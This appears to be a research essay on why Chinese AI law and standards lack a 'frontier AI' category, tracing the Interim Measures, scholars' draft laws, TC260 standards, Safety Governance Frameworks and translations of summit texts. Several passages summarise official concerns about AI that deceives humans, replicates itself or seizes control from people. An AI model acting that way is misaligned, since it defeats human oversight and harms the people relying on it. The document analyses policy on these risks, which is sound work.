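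Other Chinese scholars find the small rules inadequate. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, 王怡 (2026) writes that scattered provisions leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. She wants a dedicated AI law that includes classification and grading. According to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (杨建军, 张凌寒 and colleagues, 2024), a symposium by legal scholars, faster legislation had already become the mainstream academic view by 2024, though scholars still disagreed about what it should contain.

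The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish an official draft. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) covered an article by Wang Hongyu, an official in the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, whose views included new priorities but also continued earlier thinking. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, 国家发展和改革委员会), the economic planning agency, was still calling for faster work on the law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's (植德) *人工智能月刊* (2026).

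### Catching up in 2023

A third explanation is based on the position of Chinese companies in 2023. It has two versions, which people easily confuse. The first is that a class for the world's most capable models would have contained hardly any Chinese ones. The second is that such a class would have put extra duties on the companies the government hoped would catch up.

When the Interim Measures came out in July 2023, China had few models, if any, that matched the world's best. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer 2024) counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models, compared with a handful of dominant ones in the United States. It cites close observers who believed that the top fifteen had probably matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, by the end of 2023. Matching GPT-4 was much harder, though by some measures Baidu's ERNIE Bot (文心一言) and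 Zhipu's GLM-4 had done so by mid-2024. A special class defined by the world's best models would therefore have been nearly empty in China in July 2023. But a regulator could also have defined the class by the best Chinese models, so the shortage alone did not rule one out.

In their paper, Singer and Sheehan argue that the party uses AI to drive growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

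| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, with a gap that state planning could close | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Rules on recommendation and deep synthesis, and a campaign against large technology firms |
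| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules and a larger role for the NDRC |
| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | Close to the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Still weak | Unsettled between growth and control |

The evidence is best for the third period. After the CAC published its April 2023 draft, scholars held roundtables and proposed milder wording. Baidu, which had released its chatbot to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final text in July reflected many of the suggestions, and the NDRC signed it second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of bureaucratic influence. 川島 independently describes the final text as a sharp turn towards innovation.

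In the May 2024 draft of TC260's security standard, regulators dropped a proposed control on the models themselves. An earlier draft would have barred providers from using third-party foundation models that were not registered with the authorities. Triolo and Schaefer write that this could have amounted to a ban on foreign models, and conclude that regulators were more worried at the time about harming innovation than about the security of those models.

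It is well documented that concern for growth softened the rules. But the claim that officials considered a frontier class and dropped it to spare the leading firms is an inference, and none of these authors reports it.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Singer and Sheehan judge its abilities comparable to those of the most advanced American models and write that its success seemed to surprise China's leaders. The release made it possible to test whether China's regulatory categories had depended on Chinese companies being behind.

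Policy did change. Leaders invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level party meetings, and local governments and state-owned enterprises hurried to use DeepSeek's models. Provincial authorities in Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. In March regulators adopted the labelling rules. Xi also warned a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

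None of this created a legal class for models like R1. On 5 February, days after the release, 人民日报 (2025), the party's newspaper, wrote about domestic large models (国产大模型) and presented the growing number of filings as a sign of their usefulness. The service was still the unit of oversight in July 2026, when the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on mobile phones had completed filing, as Merits & Tree recorded.

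Chinese models had meanwhile remained close to American ones. In August 2026 a Barron's article in Mint cited an American think tank's judgement that Chinese models were "only months, not years" behind. It also described Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot had released in July, as strikingly close to the best American systems in independent tests. By then, a category for models near the world's best would have included Chinese ones.

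The test is strong evidence against the view that the rules left out the most capable models because China had too few of them. Slow drafting is a poor explanation, since the CAC published its generative AI draft less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, yet still relied on the 2023 category a year and a half after R1.

Officials may still have wanted to spare the leading firms, because the pressure for growth continued. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and American export controls still limited the supply of advanced chips. Singer and Sheehan point out that technological confidence and the economy were moving in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Their cycle therefore gives no clear forecast for this period, and they offer none. The explanation is also hard to refute, because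 a weak economy can account for the lack of new rules however good the models become.

Another possible reason is that the government had less need for a legal definition of the most capable models because it could deal with a handful of companies directly. At DeepSeek, officials singled out the most capable developer by controlling its investors and employees.

R1 also did not necessarily look more dangerous to a content regulator. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have revised their view of chatbots because a chatbot answers one user at a time. A forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. Improving a model's mathematics or programming doesn't change how many people see each answer, so the jurisdictional explanation holds up better in this test than a simple catching-up explanation.

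### Promotion and foreign vocabulary

The explanation from industrial policy is that officials used 大模型 ("large model") for something the state wanted more of, and 前沿 ("frontier") as praise. If so, they would use both terms when encouraging the industry but seldom when describing danger.

Official publicity about generative AI has largely been encouraging. In Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文), reported more than 600 million registered users of generative AI services and promised to help promote the industry. The CAC's guidelines for government offices are similarly encouraging.

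Chinese policy can promote and regulate a technology at the same time. The Interim Measures encourage generative AI and impose duties on the companies that offer it, so officials' wish to promote large models need not have stopped them from regulating the strongest ones. The positive connotation of 前沿 ("frontier") is also not evidence that a drafter considered the word and rejected it.

The CAC approved the 2023 text more than a month before Anderljung and colleagues published their definition of "frontier AI". The text's omission of the term therefore can't be explained mainly by Chinese officials' avoiding it for diplomatic reasons because it came from British and American institutions.

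The foreign origin of the term "frontier" could have mattered later. In December 2023 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the purposes of chip export controls included slowing Chinese companies' training of frontier models, according to Triolo and Schaefer. A Chinese official might reasonably be wary of a category that an American official had just used to describe what China should not have. This is conjecture, and Chinese practice gives some reason to doubt it. Sheehan found that Chinese academics, companies and state media readily adapted foreign ideas, including transparency requirements from New York City. The Interim Measures use 基础模型, the usual Chinese equivalent of Stanford's "foundation model". If origin did matter, Chinese officials would likely be more willing to accept "frontier" in a joint international text than to use it in their own rules.

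### The case for no choice at all

The simplest explanation is that engineers called their systems "large models" (大模型), officials adopted the term, and nobody weighed it against "frontier AI". This accounts well for government guidance and newspapers, where 大模型 is the ordinary term. Taken literally, it does not explain the binding rules, because the Interim Measures do not use the engineers' term.

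A weaker version of this explanation fits the rules better. The drafters may have inherited their categories from earlier internet regulation and never considered a class for the most capable models. *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (秦瑞标, 2024) makes a related criticism, tracing the Measures' approach, with its risk grades, platform duties and algorithmic transparency, to the era of traditional AI. It argues that large models differ because they have general and emergent abilities and one model can serve many applications. By this account, the drafters kept a framework that already worked for them, and its fit with the new technology was secondary.

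Differences in capability have since entered the Chinese debate, though not always as a reason for stricter rules. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, objects to early, strict regulation that treats all AI alike, regardless of capability, stage of development or setting.

The history of "deep synthesis" (深度合成) shows what evidence of a deliberate choice of words would look like. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report that called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for all AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Sheehan found no earlier use of the new term in Chinese state media. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for rules on deepfakes (深度伪造). In January 2022 the CAC used "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft rules, and an accompanying article linked the rules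 to the Central Committee's call.

The change may have hurt Tencent, because the new term covered far more than face-swapping and so did the rules. Even in this case, Sheehan could not establish whether the company lobbied for the term or regulators simply adopted it. There is much less evidence on frontier AI. The April 2023 draft had no frontier class for the final text to remove, and no comparable campaign over the term "frontier AI" has come to light.

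## 2023 to 2026: frontier AI in the Chinese versions of summit texts

The international AI summits since November 2023 allow a rough test of whether Chinese officials accept "frontier AI" more readily in joint texts than in their own. The test is rough because an official English text can have "frontier" where the Chinese version has a different word.

### Bletchley in English and in Chinese

China, 27 other countries and the European Union joined the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI. It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced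 models", along with some narrow AI systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow systems a few months earlier, so the Bletchley definition could cover a dangerous biology model that theirs leaves out. The declaration gives no figure for parameters or training compute.

The participants are most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they attribute the danger to deliberate misuse and loss of control. They say developers of frontier capabilities have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation. But each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, and the participants recognise that their approaches may differ. China could therefore agree to the whole text without changing how it regulates generative AI services.

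No official Chinese version of the Bletchley Declaration is known. A blogger posted an unofficial one, *布莱切利宣言 The Bletchley Declaration* (Cong0ks, 2024), on the Chinese website 博客园 in February 2024, with each English paragraph above its translation. Cong0ks cites the British government's page but no translator, and the mistakes suggest machine translation. The post translates "classifications and categorisations of risk" as 分类和分类 ("classification and classification"), where a Chinese official would almost certainly have written 分类分级 ("classification and grading"). It also renders "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral" as "multilateral, multilateral and bilateral".

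| English declaration | Unofficial Chinese | What happens to the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "the 'frontier' of AI" | 人工智能的“前沿” | The quotation marks survive and signal a special sense |
| "general-purpose AI models" | 通用人工智能模型 | 通用人工智能 is also the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence |
| "frontier AI systems" | 前沿人工智能系统 | Can also mean "cutting-edge AI systems" |
| "private actors developing frontier AI capabilities" | 私人行为者提高透明度，开发前沿人工智能能力 | Building such capabilities becomes one of the measures that governments agree on |

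In the last row, the Chinese version reverses the point of the sentence. In English, the governments want more transparency from companies that develop frontier capabilities. The Chinese version lists the development of frontier capabilities as something the governments want, along with more transparency, evaluation metrics and testing tools. A Chinese reader used to 前沿 as praise would see nothing odd in this.

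The blog post is very weak evidence of government usage. 前沿人工智能 is the literal translation of "frontier AI", the one a machine or a hurried translator would choose first, and no ministry had to approve it.

### How officials and state media described the summit

Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖), a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the opening session. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that the delegation wanted equal weight for development and security, more say for developing countries, and stronger "technology risk management and control". The delegation also promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), which was then two weeks old. The article mentions neither frontier AI nor the declaration. It may omit the declaration because it dates from the summit's first day, but that hardly explains the omission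 of frontier AI, which was the subject of the meeting.

Other Chinese outlets told foreign readers more. In the state newspaper China Daily, Gale and Xing's *Countries pledge AI safety cooperation at UK summit* (2023) reported that the meeting was about cutting-edge "frontier" AI, which some scientists feared could threaten humanity's existence. The article kept the word in quotation marks but gave its regulatory sense accurately. Tang's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023), in the Science and Technology Daily, introduced the summit through ChatGPT and the risks of "rapidly-developing" AI. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post ran a Reuters report, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), which described the outcome as an agreement to manage the risk from AI collectively.

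These reports are all in English, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese officials discuss the matter among themselves. Wu's speeches in China are better evidence. In the summer of 2023 he told a Beijing conference that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a page in the translation library of CSIS, an American think tank. In March 2024, more than four months after Bletchley, he spoke on AI development and governance at the China Development Forum. The China Development Research Foundation's record (2024), *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会*, reports that he described how the government keeps strengthening its 前沿性布局, roughly its "planning for frontier research". Here 前沿 ("frontier") has its scientific sense and does not imply danger. A speech about economic growth is not the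 likeliest place for the other sense, but Wu had represented China at Bletchley.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI (智谱), a Beijing developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The Chinese government took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement, which also used the term "frontier AI". The commitments were voluntary for the companies, and Zhipu's signature did not bind the government.

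Like the Bletchley definition, the Seoul commitments single out general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Signatories promised to assess the risks of these models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also promised to publish thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

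In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (中国人工智能产业发展联盟) issued its own AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek. These companies promise to set up safety teams, much as the Seoul signatories promise to assign responsibility for safety inside the company. Both groups promise to test their models and publish information about them. The Chinese companies also promise to protect data and infrastructure, which are familiar subjects in Chinese cybersecurity policy.

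The main difference is what happens after a bad test result. The Chinese commitments appear to have no counterpart to Seoul's thresholds or to the promise to stop. Without thresholds, a company has less need to define which models are at the frontier, because the same general duties can apply to all of them. The alliance's commitments do include frontier safety research, but "frontier" there could describe either the research or the models.

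In February 2025 China signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The negotiated statement dealt mainly with access, openness, work and sustainability, and did not set frontier models apart, so negotiation alone does not put the term in a text. The hosts at Bletchley had built their meeting around frontier AI, while the French had other priorities. China signed both texts, which suggests that the hosts' agenda decided whether the term "frontier AI" appeared and that China did not treat its presence as a reason to refuse.

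The evidence on the New Delhi summit of February 2026 covers what China presented there but doesn't settle which words it would accept in a joint text. Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance (I-AIIG 2026) reports that Vice Minister Chen Jiachang (陈家昌) addressed the plenary session on 19 February, presenting Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and describing China's achievements in AI. Wu's delegation had also promoted the Initiative at Bletchley in 2023.

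### The texts China drafted itself

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) published *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) on 20 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Initiative does not use 前沿 (frontier) or 大模型 (large model). It uses 人工智能 (AI) or 人工智能技术 (AI technology) throughout, without separating strong systems from weak ones.

The Initiative nevertheless raises several of the concerns behind the frontier category. It says that AI brings risks that are "hard to foresee" (难以预知) and that AI must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). It calls on countries to work together to prevent terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and on great powers to be especially careful with military uses. The Initiative applies these concerns to AI as a whole, whereas the Bletchley Declaration linked similar ones to the most capable models.

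The drafters come closest to sorting AI systems when they call for a framework to test and assess risk levels (风险等级测试评估体系) and for management by classification and grading (分类分级管理). They list no grades and do not say what should determine them. This is also true of the Interim Measures, which use the same formula.

Much of the Initiative concerns access to AI. It upholds every country's equal right to develop the technology and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that cut off supply chains. A separate category for the world's strongest models would do little to advance these aims, which may be part of the reason the Initiative does not include one.

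The Government of China's *Contribution by China* (2025), a November 2025 paper for a United Nations commission on science and technology, opens by reproducing the Initiative in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 had come out between the two texts. Chinese diplomats tend to repeat agreed wording, so the absence of 前沿 from a later text does not mean that anyone reconsidered and rejected the term. The Initiative, its presentation at two summits and its reuse at the United Nations should count as one drafting decision.

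The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (世界人工智能大会) of July 2024 produced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), opens by referring to the rapid development of "AI technologies" and to unprecedented challenges, especially for safety and ethics. It calls for safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. A passage quoted in Xinhua's *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (2024) also calls for sharing research resources, transferring technology and distributing AI infrastructure fairly (推动人工智能基础设施公平分配). The declaration again refers to 人工智能 (AI) in general.

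The Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划), from the same conference a year later, shows why counting words is unreliable. The first sentence of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "a new frontier in human development". The Chinese text, as 环球网 printed it, has 新领域, "new field", in a sentence carried over from the 2023 Initiative. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translates it literally as "a new field of human development". The translator of the ministry's version chose the word "frontier", which does not refer to a class of models here.

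The English wording probably spread more widely than the Chinese. China's representative sent the Plan to the UN secretary-general four days after its release, and the Spanish edition of the letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (United Nations, 2025), lists English as the original language. A researcher who searched for "frontier" only in English or translated versions could therefore find a sign of convergence that is absent from the Chinese text.

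The Chinese Plan does use 前沿, but in a different place and as an ordinary word of praise in a call for more research. The first of its 13 points invites governments, companies and universities to explore "frontier innovation in AI technology" (人工智能技术前沿创新) together.

*中国发布人工智能全球治理行动计划，传递出哪些信号？* (陈子帅 and 张蔚蓝, 2025), a Global Times report, gives comments on the Plan by Liang Zheng (梁正), a professor at Tsinghua University, who uses a different term for the best systems. According to the report, Liang thinks the United States leads in 先进模型 ("advanced models") while China has plenty of settings in which to use AI, so the two should cooperate. The term ranks models, as Bletchley's comparison with the most advanced systems does, but Liang uses it to discuss national strengths rather than danger.

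### Experts and the Tsinghua translation

Chinese scientists have signed texts about extreme AI risk alongside Western colleagues. The main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading researchers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Andrew Yao (姚期智), Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories of the latest declaration. The London discussions covered how to prevent AI-enabled attacks from harming whole societies. The signatories signed as individuals, though Yao and Zhang head Tsinghua institutes for computer science and for AI industry research.

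A full translation shows more clearly how frontier vocabulary enters Chinese. On 20 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, Science published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by 25 experts including Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan (薛澜), a Tsinghua professor of public policy. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), which Xue's school posted a week later, gives the article paragraph by paragraph in English and Chinese.

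The experts want regulation to tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and to relax if progress slows. They say outside auditors should have access to frontier models from the start of development. They also want developers to have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers do, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They say governments should be ready to license or halt the development of systems that might escape human control.

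| English article | Tsinghua's Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "frontier AI models" | 前沿AI模型 | None |
| "advanced AI" | 前沿AI技术 | "Frontier" now also stands for "advanced" |
| "large models" | 大模型 | None |
| "capability milestones" | 能力阈值 | "Milestones" become "thresholds" |
| "license their development" | 对这类系统的开发进行管理 | "License" becomes "manage" |

The translators kept 前沿AI (frontier AI) and 大模型 (large models) apart, a distinction that Chinese rules lacked. In their version, researchers can so far test 大模型 only by trial and error, while developers of 前沿AI should carry the burden of proof. The translators were less consistent with "advanced", which they rendered sometimes as 前沿 and sometimes as 先进, the word for ordinary technical progress. Someone reading only the Chinese therefore cannot tell when the original referred to the regulatory category and when it referred to good technology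 in general.

The original paper calls for the closest scrutiny of "the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers", whose abilities will be the most hazardous and unpredictable. The Chinese sentence mentions the few strongest systems and their dangerous abilities but omits the supercomputers. This omission bears directly on the definition, because the supercomputers are the only feature in the sentence that an official could check before testing the finished model. The translators did keep a later request that regulators monitor the use of supercomputers.

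The translators also dropped a criticism that fits Chinese law closely. The authors complain that existing government measures leave out high-risk areas "like military and R&D-stage systems", but the Chinese version mentions only the military. The Interim Measures also leave out systems still in research and development. The omission could reflect tact or censorship, but haste or a wish for brevity would also explain it, since the translators condensed the whole governance part of the article and cut whistleblower protection and incident reporting from another sentence.

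Even so, by May 2024 a leading Chinese university had published in Chinese a proposal for capability-triggered regulation, calling the systems concerned 前沿AI, so the vocabulary was available to Chinese officials who wanted it. The translation also credits China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with positive steps on 前沿AI. It evidently uses the term loosely there, to include measures that do not single out frontier models.

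### Where the pattern breaks down

The clearest counterexample is a 5 July 2024 article in the Shanghai daily 文汇报 (Wenhui Bao, 2024) about a forum at the conference that had just issued the Shanghai Declaration. Its introduction says that the potential and the safety risks of 前沿人工智能 have become easier to see, and that countries need practical cooperation against the "extreme risks" (极端风险) that rapid progress in AI might cause. Nobody had negotiated this passage with a foreign government, and it is not presented as a translation. It also uses the term in the sense of danger, since 前沿人工智能 appears next to both safety risks and extreme risks.

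The article is limited evidence because the forum took place at an international conference, and the forum's title, on the governance challenges of 人工智能前沿技术 ("frontier AI technologies"), already included the word. The article then returns to the usual subjects of Chinese regulation with a discussion of data security, in which Guo Yike (郭毅可) of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology counts about 33 countries and regions with AI laws. It never defines which systems are 前沿.

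English-language research can make the term "frontier AI" look more established in China than it is. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for "China's frontier AI governance". The phrase is the analysts' own, and the association's English name doesn't include the word "frontier". It is a reasonable description for Western readers, but it isn't evidence of Chinese usage.

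The claim that the term appears when texts are negotiated or translated and disappears when China drafts alone is therefore too broad. The 2023 Initiative supports it, since it covers the same concerns as the Bletchley text without using the category, and so does the opening of the Action Plan. But the joint text China signed in Paris has no frontier category, and a Chinese writer used the term in Wenhui Bao without translating it from a foreign text. By mid-2024 the term was in use in Chinese with its sense of danger, a year before Shanghai AI Laboratory built a risk framework around it.

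## 2023 to 2025: draft laws and standards that graded AI by other measures

While newspapers and translators were starting to use 前沿人工智能 for dangerous systems, Chinese legal scholars and standards drafters were deciding which AI systems should be subject to heavier duties. They looked mainly at how important a system is, where people use it and how many other products depend on it, rather than using a frontier category. In a few places they also mentioned computing power.

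### Draft laws by scholars

The fullest proposals for a Chinese AI law have come from academics, and none is binding. In August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (中国社会科学院) led by Zhou Hui (周辉) published version 1.0 of a model law on AI (人工智能示范法). It proposed a national AI authority that would keep a negative list (负面清单), the term Chinese investment policy uses for its list of sectors where foreign investment is restricted. Companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the AI list, while filing would be enough for everything else.

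The authority would choose what to list based on a kind of AI's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that would follow if someone attacked or misused it. Chinese law grades data in much the same way. A regulator could consider a model's abilities when estimating the harm, but the draft sets no test of ability or threshold for compute or parameters. A simple system that helps run a power grid would be a more obvious candidate for the list than a very capable chatbot.

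The model law sets separate duties for developers of foundation models (基础模型), who would publish a yearly report on social responsibility and answer to a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. It bases these duties on the model's place in the supply chain and does not limit them to severely dangerous models, the narrower class that Anderljung and colleagues had used.

Version 2.0 of the model law, from April 2024, kept the negative list and proposed reducing or removing liability for those who provide open-source AI for free. This makes sense as a way to encourage sharing, but it would also benefit developers of highly capable open-weight models.

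A second group of scholars came closer to singling out the largest models. In March 2024 Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues from several other institutions published a scholars' draft of an AI law (人工智能法（学者建议稿）). It has a class called critical AI (关键人工智能), whose developers and providers would have extra duties of safety management and risk assessment. A system could enter the class in three main ways:

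- it operates in critical information infrastructure, such as energy or finance;
- it has a major effect on important personal rights, such as life, freedom and dignity;
- it is a foundation model whose computing power, parameters or scale of use reach a certain level.

The draft therefore includes compute, parameters and scale of use, but gives no figures for them. Its term for computing power, 算力, is ambiguous. If it means training compute, this part of the definition could cover many of the same systems as Anderljung and colleagues' initial compute test. Scale of use could cover quite different ones, such as a foundation model with 300 million users whose abilities are far behind the best.

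The name "critical AI" probably comes more from Chinese cybersecurity law than from the foreign debate on frontier models. That law places heavier duties on operators of critical information infrastructure (关键信息基础设施), whose failure would harm the country. The scholars applied the same reasoning to models that many people depend on. Their draft would cover some frontier models because of their size, but it would not require officials to determine whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

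Neither draft became law, so critical AI remains a scholarly proposal. The State Council listed an AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans among the bills it was preparing for the legislature. In its 2025 plan, it replaced this with a more general commitment to legislation for the healthy development of AI.

### From TC260-003 to the national standard

Standards had more practical effect because companies use them to prepare for filing. At the end of February 2024, TC260 published TC260-003, the technical document that later became the national standard for generative AI service security. It sets no minimum size for a foundation model, which it defines as a deep neural network trained on a large amount of data for general purposes and adaptable to many downstream tasks.

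TC260-003 required any provider that built its service on another company's foundation model to choose one that had completed filing. This indirectly controlled the models themselves, because a developer that wanted Chinese firms to use its model in public products had a strong reason to file it. The requirement did not depend on ability, so a small model and one that matched the best in the world were acceptable on the same terms.

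In a short note on long-term risks, the document also told providers to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of generative AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. These are largely the abilities that Anderljung and colleagues had listed seven months earlier.

But the note came with no test. The assessment in TC260-003 covered the same kinds of risk as the later standard. A question about nerve gas might fall under terrorism or violence, and a model that refused it would pass. The assessors had no task to measure how much the model could help a chemist who got around the refusal, and no instructions for handling a model that could deceive people or copy itself.

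The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025 and kept the main tests. It replaced the requirement to use a filed foundation model with advice to disclose the model. It also appears to have dropped the note on long-term risks.

In both respects, the higher-ranking document contains less about the underlying model. The first change fits the concern for innovation that Triolo and Schaefer saw in the 2024 draft. The second change may have a simpler cause, since a standard consists of requirements that an assessor can check, which is hard to do with a general warning about self-replication. TC260 moved the discussion of extreme risks to a separate series of documents.

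### A threshold without a number

The first of these was the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (人工智能安全治理框架). TC260 released it on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The framework offers guidance to governments, companies, researchers and users, and imposes no legal duties.

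By September 2024, an official Chinese document included the main concerns of the frontier debate. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The second group includes AI that greatly reduces the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also includes automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and a future in which AI acquires resources, replicates itself and tries to seize control from humans.

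The passage on management comes close to defining a category of AI by capability. The drafters propose classifying and grading AI systems by their "features, functions, and application scenarios". They then recommend registering systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in specific industries. The registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life, including design, research and testing.

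Three features of this proposal matter for a frontier category. Its criteria include a capability, reasoning, as well as size. It could require registration based on a system's strength, regardless of which industry used it. Its safety requirement would begin before release, at a stage the Interim Measures exempt.

The framework gives no figure for the threshold and no test of reasoning, so a developer in 2024 could not have worked out whether its own model had crossed it. It also names no agency to run the register and does not connect the threshold to the dangers it lists. To limit the spread of weapons knowledge, for example, it recommends keeping sensitive data out of training and tracing the final use of AI systems, whatever their computing power.

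The scholars' draft had similarly combined size with important settings six months earlier. There is no evidence that TC260 took the idea from it, and European and American rules with compute thresholds were already well known. Still, the resemblance shows that Chinese drafters could set a threshold for powerful models without calling them frontier models.

### Five levels of risk

Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document "exploring risk grading methods". *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, classes it as non-binding guidance.

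Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reported for China Daily that the drafters' preface refers to new developments: reasoning models that had greatly increased AI's intellectual abilities, and efficient open models that had made AI easier to deploy. The drafters also warn that AI might one day make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and compete with humans for control. Version 1.0 had already raised the possibility of losing control, but version 2.0 made preventing it one of its governing principles.

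Version 2.0 also has more on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The drafters warn that open foundation models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that defects in a base model could spread to the products built on it. They propose stronger assessment of how such defects spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

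The new system grades AI by three criteria, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as application scenario, level of intelligence and application scale. Sheehan and Singer word them slightly differently. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The top four closely resemble the grades that Chinese emergency law gives to accidents and disasters according to how much harm they do.

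SESEC describes the change from 1.0 as a move from grading AI systems to grading AI risks. This matters for powerful models because one model can have several grades at once, one for each use. A model that meets a threshold of reasoning ability meets it wherever it runs, but its risk depends on what people use it for and how many people use it.

The grades were meant to lead to more specific rules. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk categorisation and grading. SESEC gives the title of a planned national standard as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*, so the application is again the thing to be graded. Under the framework, regulators in each sector are also meant to adapt the system to their own field. A health regulator could easily do this for medical software, but a general-purpose model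 doesn't belong to a single sector, so there is no obvious regulator to grade it.

### Is "level of intelligence" a capability test?

Of the three criteria, only the level of intelligence concerns the system itself. Two hospitals of the same size that use AI for the same task could receive different grades if their systems differ in level of intelligence. The framework takes capability into account to that extent, unlike the Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025.

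The meaning of the criterion is less certain. The usual Chinese phrase, 智能化水平, can describe how far a factory or car works without human help, or how well a model solves hard problems. If the criterion means autonomy, a simple program that opens and closes valves all day without supervision would rank above a model that can find unknown software flaws but does nothing until an engineer types a question. The order would reverse if the criterion means problem-solving ability.

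A test for frontier models needs a list of dangerous abilities, a way to measure each one, and a threshold for additional duties, not just a scale of general intelligence. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report such measures for Framework 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer call the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". They also judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one, so the drafters may not have had suitable tests.

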